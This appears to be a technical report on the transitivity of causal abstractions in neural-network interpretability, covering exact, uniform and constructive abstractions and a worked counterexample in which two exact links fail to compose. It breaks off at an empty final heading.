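# Do causal abstractions of neural networks compose? Exact and approximate chains

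## What does it mean for one causal model to abstract another?

A simple causal model abstracts a more detailed causal model of the same system if it correctly predicts, in its own coarser terms, the effects of intervening on the detailed one. For example, a litre of gas contains roughly 10²² particles, but a physicist can predict the effect of heating it from temperature and pressure alone, because the prediction agrees with what a calculation over all the particles would give. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) formally defines this kind of agreement.

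The definition has since become important in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover intelligible algorithms from trained neural networks. Anyone with access to a network can read its weights, but the weights alone explain very little. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose a test for whether a short algorithm is a faithful account of a network, which is to write both as causal models and check whether the algorithm abstracts the network. In practice, researchers often work in stages, reducing the network to a model of intermediate size and then reducing that model again. The question of transitivity is whether the last model still abstracts the network.

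### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a *mechanism*, a rule that sets its value from the values of the others. For example, a network that adds three digits a, b and c might first add a and b and then add c to the result. Written as a causal model, which this report calls the middle model, this hypothesis has five variables (a, b, c, S and O) and two nontrivial mechanisms, S = a + b and O = S + c. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same example with different letters.

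The digits a, b and c have no causes inside the model, so running it on an input means setting their values. A *state* assigns a value to every variable, and Solve(M) denotes the state that satisfies all the mechanisms of a model M. If no variable affects its own causes, there is exactly one such state. For a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, that state has S = 3 and O = 5.

An *intervention*, do(X = x), replaces the mechanism of X with the constant x and lets the rest of the model respond. Under do(S = 5), with the same digits as before, O becomes 7, while a and b stay at 1 and 2 even though they no longer add up to S. If we observed S = 5, we could infer that a and b add up to 5, but by forcing S to 5 we learn only how S affects variables downstream.

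A trained network fits the definition of a causal model. Its variables are the activations of its neurons, and each neuron's mechanism is the weighted sum and activation function that compute its activation from those of earlier neurons. An experimenter can pause the computation at any layer, set an activation to any number and resume. For this reason Geiger, Lu and colleagues call networks "completely closed and controlled systems", and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues contrast them with brains, economies and the weather, whose small parts nobody can measure or set exactly.

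Full access to a system does not guarantee that we understand it, though. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied the standard toolkit of neuroscience to a fully observable microprocessor and failed to recover its meaningful high-level properties, as Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) recall in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. We also need a criterion for distinguishing valid high-level accounts from invalid ones.

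### Two maps and one equation

To compare two models, one has to translate between them. The *state map* τ turns a state of the detailed model M into a state of the simpler model M\*. The *intervention map* ω turns interventions on M into interventions on M\*. The model M\* is an *exact transformation* of M under τ and ω if every allowed intervention i satisfies

τ(Solve(M under i)) = Solve(M\* under ω(i)).

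The equation compares two ways of getting from an intervention i on the detailed model M to a state of M\*. One is to carry out i, let M settle, and translate the resulting state with τ. The other is to translate i with ω and carry out the translated intervention in M\*. The transformation is exact if both ways lead to the same state of M\* for every allowed intervention i.

For the digits, let a top model keep only the parities of S, c and O, that is, whether each is odd or even. Its one mechanism makes O odd when exactly one of S and c is odd. The state map discards a and b and replaces the other three numbers with their parities. The intervention map sends do(S = 5) to do(parity of S = odd) and treats c in the same way, since setting an input is also an intervention. Four cases, worked along both routes, look like this:

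| Middle model | Resulting O | Its parity | Top model | Resulting parity of O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2, do(S = 5) | 7 | odd | c even, do(S odd) | odd |
| c = 2, do(S = 8) | 10 | even | c even, do(S even) | even |
| c = 3, do(S = 5) | 8 | even | c odd, do(S odd) | even |
| c = 3, do(S = 8) | 11 | odd | c odd, do(S even) | odd |

S can take 19 values (0 to 18) and c can take 10, which makes 190 combinations. The four rows cover all of them because the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of its terms.

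Most ways of coarsening the numbers would fail. Suppose the top model recorded whether S is at least 10, whether c is at least 5 and whether O is at least 15. With c = 2, do(S = 10) gives O = 12 and do(S = 18) gives O = 20. Both interventions translate to "make S large while c is small", but O is small in one case and large in the other, so no mechanism in the top model can be right for both. Rubenstein and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. Researchers long treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their trials contradicted one another. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so two diets could raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart.

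The definition requires ω to be surjective and to preserve order. Surjectivity means that every intervention on the simple model is the translation of at least one intervention on the detailed model; otherwise the simple model would include experiments that nobody could carry out. Preserving order means that if one intervention extends another by fixing additional variables, their translations must stand in the same relation. Without the order requirement, Rubenstein and colleagues show, the detailed model with no intervention could correspond to the simple model under an intervention. Their version of the definition also covers models with random noise and compares probability distributions. Networks are deterministic for most purposes here, so the comparison is between single states.

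Whether one model abstracts another depends on the set of allowed interventions as well as on the maps. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with two light bulbs and no access to the switch. An experimenter can remove a bulb but cannot turn one on, so the set includes do(bulb = off) but not do(bulb = on). In the digit example, the top model has no variables for a and b, so the claim of abstraction leaves out interventions on a or b alone. It covers interventions that fix both S and c.

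A *constructive abstraction* is an exact transformation in which each high-level variable stands for its own separate group of low-level variables. Exact transformations in general don't require such groups. The *alignment* specifies the groups and which of their values correspond to each value of the high-level variable. Some low-level variables may belong to no group, as with a and b in the parity model. For the digit network, a researcher might align S with the activations at one location, L, and O with the output neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any alignment can be broken down into dropping variables, merging variables and merging values.

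### Testing the relation on a network

It is obvious how to set S to 5 in the middle model but not in the network, where L holds a long vector of numbers and nobody knows in advance which vector represents 5. *Interchange interventions* get around this problem by taking the vector from another run. The experimenter runs the network on a source input, records the activations at L, and pastes them into a run on a base input. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the middle model replaces S = 3 with the source's S = 9 and outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 after the same transplant at L, it passes the test for this pair. The 1,000 inputs give a million ordered pairs of base and source. Geiger, Lu and colleagues show that if every pair passes, and the corresponding tests for the location that stores c pass too, the middle model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

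The method also assigns each vector that the network produces at L the value that S has on the same input. Vectors that no input produces get no value, so τ is defined for only some states of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow such partial maps. If (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) produced the same vector at L, that vector would need to have the values 3 and 9 at once, and the claimed abstraction would be false for this alignment.

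*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. IIA equals ordinary accuracy if source and base are always the same input, but it is generally a much stricter test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that answers all four of its possible inputs correctly but has an IIA of 81.25%. The high-level model has two internal variables, with 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each, and the network's output differs from the high-level model's on six of the 32 interventions.

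An IIA score also depends on how much the high-level model distinguishes. If the network's output stays at 6 after the earlier transplant from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), the result counts as a failure against the middle model, because the right answer was 12, but as a success against the parity model, because 6 and 12 are both even. A source such as (4, 4, 6), for which S = 8, would reveal the failure even against the parity model, since the output should then be 11, which is odd. A network whose outputs were odd or even at random would still score about 50% against the parity model, so 90% against that model is a weaker result than 90% against the middle model.

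IIA compares only outputs, whereas the exactness condition compares whole states. If a transplant disturbs another internal variable without affecting the output, IIA misses the disturbance. To gauge how serious this is, Méloux and colleagues built six controlled cases, each with a valid abstraction and a subtly invalid one. IIA distinguished the two in only two cases.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues constructed an exact abstraction by hand-setting the weights of a small network so that it solves a logical task about pairs of shapes in the same way as a three-step algorithm. The two models agree on all 81 inputs and under every interchange intervention, of which there are 81² with one source and 81³ with two. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) calls perfect abstraction unlikely for networks trained on complex empirical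 tasks, and uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as a graded substitute. Training rewards correct answers but doesn't require a network to reach them through a single simple sequence of steps.

Even for addition, a causal model may fit a network only partly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. At each layer, they looked for a part of the activations that behaves like some intermediate quantity. Up to layer 4 the three numbers are still separate, and at layer 11 the network has finished adding. In the layers between, the hypothesis that it adds the first two numbers first, which is the middle model again, does better than the rival orders of addition but is only partly accurate. The only model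 that fits perfectly at every layer adds all three numbers in a single step, so it doesn't describe how the addition happens.

Pîslar and colleagues infer that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs. They also ask whether an explanation is mostly right when 70% of interchange interventions succeed, or whether it could be completely misleading. Earlier work looked for the largest set of inputs on which the abstraction holds perfectly, a standard under which one failed intervention is enough to reject the hypothesis. Pîslar and colleagues instead assign different inputs to different high-level models. At layer 7, these combinations explain more inputs than any single model when the required interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 90% or higher. The resulting description is more accurate, but the algorithm is more complicated.

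### Chains of abstractions

A *chain* is a sequence of abstraction steps, or *links*, in which each link's simple model is the next link's detailed model. The digit example has two links, from the network to the middle model and from the middle model to the parities. Engineers have long thought about computers this way. The benchmark that Méloux and colleagues assembled includes the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, at the levels of transistors, logic gates and machine instructions.

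Interpretability researchers use chains of abstractions because the gap between a network's weights and a short algorithm is usually too large to cross in one step. They often start by finding a circuit, a part of the network that seems to carry out the behaviour of interest, and then explain the circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as an abstraction of a circuit, and counts it as faithful if its output stays within a fixed distance of the circuit's output. Any conclusion about the whole network therefore also depends on how the circuit relates to the network.

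In the digit example, checking the link from the network to the middle model takes up to a million interchange interventions on S alone. Checking the link from the middle model to the parities takes four lines of arithmetic and no runs of the network. If the links compose, the parity claim about the network needs no further experiments, and neither does any other claim that follows from the middle model, such as one about remainders on division by three. Checking short links separately also makes failures easier to diagnose. If a direct test of the parity model fails, the error may be in the parities or in the assumption that the network ever computes a + b, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

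All of this depends on the links composing. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that exact links compose under their definition: if the middle model is an exact transformation of the network, and the parity model is an exact transformation of the middle model, then the parity model is an exact transformation of the network. But other definitions of abstraction restrict the maps and the allowed interventions differently. Researchers with trained networks face the approximate case. If the network matches the middle model on only 90% of interventions, and a further simplification is also slightly off, how far from the network can the last model be, and can that be calculated from the figures for the separate links?

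## Do exact transformations compose?

Exact transformations compose, and the proof is short. Let A, B and C be causal models, which in the running example are the network, the middle model and the parity model. If B is an exact transformation of A under the maps τ₁ and ω₁, and C is an exact transformation of B under τ₂ and ω₂, then C is an exact transformation of A. The state map from A to C applies τ₁ and then τ₂, and the intervention map applies ω₁ and then ω₂. This is Lemma 5 of Rubenstein and colleagues. They use it to show that one can drop a set of variables from a model, such as those that affect nothing else, by proving the result for a single variable and then using the lemma to extend it to the whole set.

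### The proof

In a model with random noise, an intervention leads to a probability distribution over states. Pushing a distribution through a state map means translating every state and adding up the probabilities of states with the same translation. For example, if c is a random digit and an experimenter sets S to 5 in the middle model, O is equally likely to be any of the ten numbers from 5 to 14. Five of them are odd, so pushing this distribution through τ₂ gives odd parity a probability of one half.

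Now let i be any allowed intervention on A. Carry it out and push the resulting distribution through τ₁. Because B is an exact transformation of A, the result is the distribution of B under ω₁(i). Push this distribution through τ₂. Because ω₁(i) is an allowed intervention on B, and C is an exact transformation of B, the result is the distribution of C under ω₂(ω₁(i)). Without noise, the argument is one line about single states:

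τ₂(τ₁(Solve(A under i))) = τ₂(Solve(B under ω₁(i))) = Solve(C under ω₂(ω₁(i))).

The two ends of this line are the two routes from i to a state of C, and they agree. For instance, suppose i pastes the vector that represents 5 into the location L while c is 2. Translating the network's state gives S = 5, c = 2 and O = 7, and then S odd, c even and O odd in the parity model. Translating the intervention gives do(S = 5, c = 2) and then do(S odd, c even), under which the parity model also makes O odd. The proof assumes nothing about the mechanisms or about how much smaller each model is than the last.

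The combined intervention map must also be surjective and preserve order. Since ω₂ is surjective, any intervention on the parity model, such as "S even, c odd", is the translation of some intervention on the middle model, for example do(S = 8, c = 3). Since ω₁ is surjective, that intervention is the translation of one on the network. The combined map therefore reaches every intervention on C, and by the same argument every intervention on the last model of a longer chain has a counterpart on the network. The combined map also preserves order, because if one intervention on the network extends another, ω₁ preserves that relation and so does ω₂.

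The order condition matters when an experimenter intervenes in stages. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example in which X₁ is always 1, X₂ is random, and X₃ is their sum plus noise. The simpler model keeps only X₃ and the total T = X₁ + X₂. If an experimenter sets X₂ to 0, T becomes 1, and if the experimenter then also sets X₁ to 0, T becomes 0. Translating these interventions to do(T = 1) and do(T = 0) gives the correct distributions, and leaving the detailed model alone translates to leaving the simpler one alone. But the order condition rules out this translation, because the second step only adds an intervention in the detailed model, while in the simpler model do(T = 0) contradicts do(T = 1).

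The condition applies only from the detailed model to the simple one. If it also applied in reverse, ω would have to be one-to-one, and do(S = 5) and do(S = 7) could not both translate to "S odd".

### Chains in which some interventions drop out

Lemma 5 assumes that ω₁ and ω₂ translate every allowed intervention. Geiger and colleagues allow both τ and ω to be partial. The exactness equation then has to hold only for the interventions that ω translates, and it counts as false if one of them leads to a state where τ is undefined. They restate the lemma with an added condition, so that exact transformations compose "when these compositions are all defined".

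The composite covers an intervention on the network if ω₁ translates it and ω₂ translates the result. For any such intervention, exactness guarantees that τ₁ is defined on the network's state and τ₂ on the middle model's state. Adding a link can remove interventions from the covered set but cannot add any. If both links use the same set of interventions on the middle model, every intervention on the last model still corresponds to at least one on the network. If they use different sets, the composite may cover nothing, even though each link is exact.

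A fourth model of the digit example shows how much can drop out. It keeps only the inputs a, b and c and the output O, with the single mechanism O = a + b + c. It sits directly above the middle model because the parity model has already discarded a and b. Replacing S with a + b in the middle model produces it. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that removing a variable this way is exact in a model without cycles, as long as no allowed intervention touches that variable.

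This proviso excludes do(S = 5). On the input (1, 2, 2), the intervention makes O equal to 7, while the input-output model gives 5. Translating it as do(O = 7) would violate the order condition, because an experimenter who has set S to 5 can also set O to 9, and do(O = 9) would then have to extend do(O = 7), which it contradicts. So ω has to leave interventions on S untranslated.

There are 1,000 ordinary runs of the network, one per input, and 19,000 runs in which the experimenter also overwrites S with one of its 19 values. The three simpler models cover them as follows:

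| Experiment on the network | Middle model | Parity model | Input-output model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run (1,000) | yes | no | yes |
| Run with S overwritten (19,000) | yes | yes | no |

The chain from the network through the middle model to the input-output model has two exact links, but their composition implies only that the network adds correctly on 1,000 inputs. The same would be true of a network that had memorised the 1,000 answers and never computed a + b. The composition implies nothing about do(S = s) for any s. That information is in the link from the network to the middle model, and it is lost if we keep only the endpoints of the chain.

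The "no" for ordinary runs in the parity column has a more technical cause. S has no mechanism in the parity model, so every run has to set it. The run on (1, 2, 2) would translate to "S odd, c even", and the same run with S overwritten by 4 would translate to "S even, c even". On the network, the second experiment extends the first, but their translations conflict. Excluding ordinary runs is harmless, because overwriting S with the value it already has gives the same state as an ordinary run.

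Coverage can also change when a link discards no information about states. A quantity such as S is often spread over many neurons, so researchers change coordinates and look for S along some direction in the space of activations. Geiger and colleagues prove that such a change of coordinates is an exact transformation if the state map is one-to-one and onto, and that the state map then determines a suitable intervention map. Setting one of the new coordinates changes many neurons at once while leaving the other new coordinates free. This differs from replacing any one neuron's mechanism with a constant, which is one reason they widen the notion of intervention to include operations that compute a new mechanism from the old one. A chain that begins with this link covers interventions on directions, but in general it no longer covers interventions on single neurons.

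### From the chain back to its links

Suppose the middle model B and the parity model C are both exact transformations of the network A. Then C is an exact transformation of B if the translation from A to C passes through B. That is, there must be maps τ₂ and ω₂ from B to C such that translating directly from A to C is the same as applying τ₁ and then τ₂ to states, and ω₁ and then ω₂ to interventions.

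To see why, let k be any intervention on B that ω₂ translates. Since ω₁ is surjective, k = ω₁(i) for some intervention i on A. Then

τ₂(Solve(B under k)) = τ₂(τ₁(Solve(A under i))) = Solve(C under ω₂(ω₁(i))) = Solve(C under ω₂(k)).

The first equality holds because B is an exact transformation of A, the next because C is an exact transformation of B, and the last because k = ω₁(i). The map ω₂ is also surjective, since every intervention on C has a counterpart on A and the translation from A to C passes through B.

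We must check separately that ω₂ preserves the order on interventions. ω₁ might send two unrelated interventions on A to two interventions on B, one of which extends the other, and then nothing known about A and C would constrain how ω₂ treats that pair. This problem does not arise in the digit network, because an experimenter who has overwritten the location of c can always overwrite L as well.

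The requirement that the state map pass through B is also needed. If C recorded the sign of a neuron that τ₁ discards, C could be an exact transformation of the network, but B's state would not determine C's.

This result is most useful when a link fails. The threshold model from the previous section, which records only whether S, c and O are large, fails on the middle model. If the middle model abstracts the network exactly, the two interventions that expose this failure have counterparts in the network. We can then conclude, without running the network, that the threshold model also fails on it under the maps that pass through the middle model.

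The parity model can be an exact transformation of both the network and a middle model even when the middle model doesn't abstract the network. For example, a faulty middle model could compute S = a + b as before but then O = S + c + 2. It is wrong on every input. On (1, 2, 2) it outputs 7, whereas the network outputs 5. After the transplant from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), it outputs 14 and the network outputs 12. But adding 2 never changes whether a number is odd or even, so the parity model is an exact transformation of both the faulty model and the network. On the network, interchange intervention accuracy would be 100% for the parity model and 0% for the faulty middle model.

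Any other even constant in place of 2 would produce the same result, so infinitely many wrong middle models are compatible with a perfect parity model. Directly testing the last model in a chain therefore provides no evidence for the particular models in between. Finding out how the network computes O requires testing the middle model on the network itself. The direct test is enough to support a conclusion about parity alone, even if the middle model is wrong.

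### How far the result extends

Lemma 5 is only as informative as the definition of exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this definition is too weak. Suppose we run any two unrelated models, say a network that adds digits and a model of a thermostat, on one fixed input each and allow no interventions. If the state maps send every state of one model to the single state in which the other ends up, each model is an exact transformation of the other. By Lemma 5, the chain from the network to the thermostat and back is then exact, even though it loses all the information along the way. Geiger and colleagues' definition rules out this example because it requires the state map to reach every state of the simpler model.

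Beckers and Halpern respond with *uniform transformations*. A *context* is a setting of the inputs from outside the model. A transformation is uniform if, for every probability distribution over the detailed model's contexts, some distribution over the simple model's contexts makes the transformation exact. The thermostat example fails this test because it depends on a single convenient input.

Uniform transformations also compose. Given any distribution over contexts of A, the link from A to B gives a distribution over contexts of B, the link from B to C then gives one over contexts of C, and the composite is exact by Lemma 5. When there are at most countably many allowed interventions, a single map between contexts can work for every distribution, and these maps also compose along a chain. In the digits example, the context (1, 2, 2) stays the same in the middle model and becomes (odd,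 even) in the parity model.

Treating inputs as contexts also puts the ordinary runs back in the parity column. An ordinary run then involves no intervention at any level, so overwriting S extends it in the parity model just as it does in the network. Beckers and Halpern also define stricter notions (abstraction, strong abstraction and constructive abstraction) in which the state map determines the intervention map.

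Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, give a proof that covers several definitions at once. They use category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, and treat an intervention as one kind of *query*, a process from a model's inputs to its outputs. A query Q on the detailed model and a query Q\* on the simple model are consistent if running Q and then translating the output gives the same result as translating the input and then running Q\*.

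Exact transformations compose because this consistency condition can be applied twice. Let Q, Q′ and Q″ be matching queries on A, B and C. Because the lower link is consistent, running Q and translating the output to B and then to C gives the same result as translating the input to B, running Q′ and translating the output to C. Because the upper link is consistent, this is also the same as translating the input to B and then to C, and running Q″.

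Lorenz and Tull distinguish two ways of matching queries. In an *upward* abstraction, a partial map takes queries on the detailed model to queries on the simple one, as ω does in an exact transformation. In a *downward* abstraction, each query on the simple model maps to one query on the detailed model. In the digit example, a single downward match could connect "set S to a given value" with "write the corresponding vector into L". Filling in the 19 possible values of S gives upward matches for do(S = 0), do(S = 1) and so on.

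They show that each kind is closed under composition, and their framework includes exact transformations, constructive abstraction and abstraction through interchange interventions as special cases. It also allows the detailed model to be a quantum circuit. As in Lemma 5, two links compose only if both refer to the same set of queries on the middle model.

One framework requires an additional condition. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) uses *causal spaces*. For every group of variables and every way of setting them, a causal space gives the resulting probability distribution over all the variables. It does not include mechanisms.

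A transformation between two causal spaces consists of a map ρ, which assigns each old variable to a new one, and a map κ, which turns old states into new states and may do so at random. The new value of a variable may depend only on the old variables that ρ assigns to it. κ must turn the old distribution without interventions into the new one. For every group of new variables that ρ reaches, intervening and then applying κ must also give the same distribution as applying κ and then intervening. This must hold for every state, whatever its probability, so Buchholz and colleagues argue that Beckers and Halpern's criticism of exact transformations doesn't apply to this definition.

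A transformation is an abstraction if its map ρ reaches all the new variables. Otherwise, it can embed a small model in a larger one and fill in the missing variables at random. Buchholz and colleagues prove (Lemma 6.1) that two transformations compose if the one applied first is an abstraction, whichever kind the second is.

Their counterexample shows why the condition is necessary. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let Y be their sum plus standard normal noise. The first transformation embeds a model that contains only X₁ and Y in the full model by drawing X₂ from its distribution given X₁ and Y, which has mean (y − x₁)/2 and variance 1/2. The second simplifies the full model to one that contains only the sum X₁ + X₂ and Y.

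Both steps are valid transformations, but their composite is not. The composite gives the sum a random value with mean (x₁ + y)/2. If x₁ is 1, that mean is 3 when y is 5 and 1 when y is 1, so the sum depends on its own effect, Y. The definition forbids this because ρ assigns only X₁ to the sum. Interventions also fail, because an experimenter who controls only X₁ cannot set X₁ + X₂ to a chosen value.

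If every link in a chain simplifies the previous model, the chain satisfies the condition automatically. In a longer chain, it is enough for every link except the last to be an abstraction. The condition is no longer guaranteed if a researcher adds a variable to a model partway along the chain, inferring its value from the other variables, and then simplifies further.

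## Does the choice of allowed interventions break the chain?

The choice of allowed interventions can break the chain under the strictest definitions of abstraction. In an exact transformation, the researcher chooses the intervention map ω, and links are composed by composing their maps. Beckers and Halpern instead compute ω from the state map τ, and their strictest definitions require the abstraction to hold for every intervention that this ω translates. Two links can each meet this requirement while the chain fails it, because the ω computed for the whole chain can translate interventions that the first link's ω does not. The links do compose if the researcher fixes a set of interventions on the most detailed model and translates that set through each link in turn.

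### Why Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition

Uniform transformations, which must hold for every distribution over contexts, rule out pairings such as the digit network and the thermostat, but they leave two gaps.

The first gap is that the intervention map ω can be chosen freely. Take two models of the same binary variables, X₁ and X₂. In the first, X₂ copies X₁. In the second, both variables get their values from outside and neither affects the other. Suppose the only allowed interventions are do(X₁ = x) in the first model and do(X₁ = x, X₂ = x) in the second. Let the state map τ be the identity, and let ω match these interventions with each other. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, since both variables always end up equal to x. Yet the models disagree about whether X₁ causes X₂. The disagreement doesn't show because the intervention in the second model sets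 X₂ directly to the value that the mechanism gives it in the first. Since τ is the identity, ω should be the identity too, and the two models then no longer match.

The second gap allows the supposedly simpler model to contain more than the detailed one. We can add to any model a binary switch that affects every other variable. When the switch is on, all mechanisms work as before, and when it is off, they do something arbitrary. If τ always maps to states where the switch is on, the enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the original. Beckers and Halpern close this gap by requiring τ to be surjective, so that every state of the simpler model corresponds under τ to some state of the detailed one.

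### How τ determines ω

To close the first gap, they identify an intervention with the set of states that it leaves open. Write [i] for all the states in which the variables that i sets have the values that i gives them, with every other variable free to take any value in its range. The intervention i translates to j if

τ([i]) = [j],

that is, if translating all the states compatible with i gives exactly the states compatible with j. There is at most one such j. If there is none, i has no translation.

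Their voting example shows how the rule works. In the detailed model, 99 people vote for or against a proposition after a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The simpler model replaces the voters with three groups of 33 and records only each group's number of votes in favour and the overall result. Fixing all 33 votes in the first group fixes its total and leaves everything else open, so it translates to setting that total. Fixing only the third voter's vote to "for" allows the first group's total to be anything from 1 to 33, but not 0. This has no translation, because an intervention on the simpler model either sets the group's total or leaves all 34 possible totals open.

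Beckers and Halpern use the rule in three increasingly strict definitions. In a *τ-abstraction*, the researcher still chooses the allowed interventions on the detailed model, but τ determines their translations. Every context of the detailed model must also correspond to a context of the simpler one in a way that makes the two routes agree for every allowed intervention. A *strong abstraction* removes the researcher's choice, because it must hold for every intervention that has a translation, and the translations must include all possible interventions on the simpler model. A *constructive abstraction* is a strong abstraction in which each variable of the simpler model has its own separate group of variables in the detailed model.

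| Notion | Intervention map ω | Interventions it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or uniform transformation | chosen by the researcher | a declared set |
| τ-abstraction | computed from τ | a declared set |
| Strong abstraction | computed from τ | every intervention with a translation |
| Constructive abstraction | computed from τ, group by group | every intervention with a translation |

Requiring an abstraction to handle every translatable intervention, instead of a declared set, rules out some sensible models. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a model describes a falling object by its velocity v, height h and mass m, and a simpler model records only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting the mass to 2 leaves every pair of energies possible, because v and h can still take any value, so the rule translates it to the empty intervention. But if v, h and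 m are all 1, setting the mass to 2 doubles both energies, while the simpler model predicts no change under the empty intervention. They recover a useful τ-abstraction by allowing only the empty intervention and those that set all three variables together.

In another example, the simpler model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of a 100 × 100 grid. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so fixing the upper half also restricts the count on the left. Strong abstraction fails because it requires an intervention on the pixels that translates to setting one count alone, and none exists. A declared set of interventions that fix both halves at once is enough for a τ-abstraction.

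Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction that meets a few minor technical conditions is also constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) disputes this with examples of strong abstractions in which the high-level variables do not correspond to separate groups of low-level variables. Transitivity can fail whether or not the conjecture is true, because it fails in a chain of two constructive links.

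### A chain of two exact links that fails

Uniform transformations compose, but Beckers and Halpern state no such theorem for the stricter notions. The following counterexample, derived here from their definitions, is small enough to check by hand.

All variables are binary. The detailed model has an input X and three other variables, with mechanisms B = X, A = B and O = A, so the input passes from B to A to O. The context supplies X, and an experimenter can overwrite any of the other three.

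Link 1 merges B and A into one variable Y, whose value is the pair (B, A). In the middle model, Y = (X, X) and O equals the second entry of Y. Setting both B and A translates to setting Y, and setting O translates to setting O. Setting only B or only A has no translation. For instance, do(B = 1) allows Y to be (1, 0) or (1, 1), but no intervention on the middle model leaves exactly two of Y's four values open. The link is exact for every intervention it translates, because O copies A in one model and the A entry of Y in the other.

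Link 2 keeps only the A entry, renamed Z. In the top model, Z = X and O = Z. Setting Y to (b, a) translates to setting Z to a, and this link is also exact because O depends only on the A entry. Both links are constructive abstractions in the strict sense, because their translations include every possible intervention on the simpler model and each simpler variable has its own group.

The composite state map takes (B, A, O) to (A, O). The table shows the results for X = 0, where the top model has Z = 0 and O = 0 without intervention.

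| Intervention on the detailed model | Translation through both links | Translation computed from the composite τ | Resulting A and O | Top model's Z and O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set nothing | set nothing | set nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| do(B = 0, A = 1) | do(Z = 1) | do(Z = 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| do(A = 1) | has none | do(Z = 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| do(B = 1) | has none | set nothing | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

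The last row breaks the chain. The composite map discards B, so fixing B is compatible with every combination of A and O, and the rule treats do(B = 1) as no intervention. But B determines A, and A determines O, so both change whenever the value forced on B differs from X.

No other top model would help. In the detailed model, do(B = 0) makes A and O 0, and do(B = 1) makes them 1. Both interventions translate to "set nothing", so the top model would have to be in two different states under the same intervention in the same context.

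Each of B, A and O can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which gives 27 interventions on the detailed model. Link 1 translates the 15 that set both B and A or neither, while the composite τ translates all 27. Of the 12 additional interventions, the six that set A but not B happen to work. The six that set B but not A each fail for one of the two values of X.

The same problem arises in the digit example. Suppose that an experimenter can overwrite the digits as well as S and O. Merge a, b and S into one triple, and then keep only the parities of the S entry, c and O. Both steps are exact on every intervention they translate. The composite τ turns do(a = 5) into no intervention, although on the input (2, 2, 2) do(a = 5) changes S from 4 to 7 and O from 6 to 9. The result is just the parity model of the middle model. It describes well what follows from S and c, but it is not a constructive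 abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense, even though both links leading to it are constructive.

### Where the extra interventions come from

The rule for ω compares sets of states without accounting for the mechanisms. The set [do(B = 1)] includes states in which A is 0, although the model never reaches them unless someone also sets A. Link 1 records B, so fixing B restricts Y, and the rule correctly finds no equivalent intervention. After link 2 discards B, the sets no longer show this restriction, but fixing B still affects A.

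However, the ω computed from the composite τ agrees with the links wherever both provide a translation. Suppose link 1 translates i to ω₁(i) and link 2 translates that to ω₂(ω₁(i)). By the rule, τ₁([i]) = [ω₁(i)] and τ₂([ω₁(i)]) = [ω₂(ω₁(i))]. Applying τ₁ and then τ₂ to [i] therefore gives [ω₂(ω₁(i))], as the rule requires for the composite to translate i to ω₂(ω₁(i)). The computed ω differs from the links only by adding interventions, and only those added interventions can fail.

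Such additions are especially easy to miss when variables are merged, because a merge removes partial interventions without changing anything else. In the falling-object example, the first link can merge v, h and m into one triple. This link is exact and translates only interventions on all three variables together. The second link then computes the two energies from the triple and is exact on every intervention that fixes the triple. Neither link translates an intervention on the mass alone, but the composite does, and it fails for the reason already given.

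### Carrying the allowed set along the chain

The repair is to treat the set of allowed interventions as part of the claim. If link 1 is a τ-abstraction on a declared set I of interventions on the detailed model, and link 2 is a τ-abstraction on ω₁(I), the set that link 1 translates I into on the middle model, then the composite is a τ-abstraction on I. Both state maps are surjective, so their composite is too, and the maps between contexts compose in the same way. By the previous argument, the computed ω agrees with ω₂(ω₁(i)) for every i in I, and the two routes then agree by the same reasoning as in Lemma 5.

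In the counterexample, the declared set consists of the 15 interventions that link 1 translates. They translate to all 15 interventions on the middle model, and from there to all nine on the top model. The composite is exact on the whole set, and it fails to be a strong abstraction only because the strict definition also covers the other 12 interventions.

If the two links declare different sets on the middle model, the intervention set I has to shrink to the interventions that both links translate. A chain can also hold on more interventions than the carried set guarantees. Here the six interventions on A alone would pass a direct test, so the composite is exact on 21 of the 27 interventions. The links give no reason to expect this, so a researcher who wants the larger set has to test the additional interventions on the detailed model.

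Rubenstein and colleagues similarly require that no allowed intervention touch a dropped variable. In the counterexample, dropping B directly while allowing do(B = 1) would violate their condition. The violation is harder to see in the two-step chain because link 1 only merges and link 2 only discards part of a value. The carried set allows slightly more than their condition does, because it includes interventions that set B and A together. These are harmless, since B influences the rest of the model only through A, and fixing A cuts that path.

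### How other definitions treat the composite

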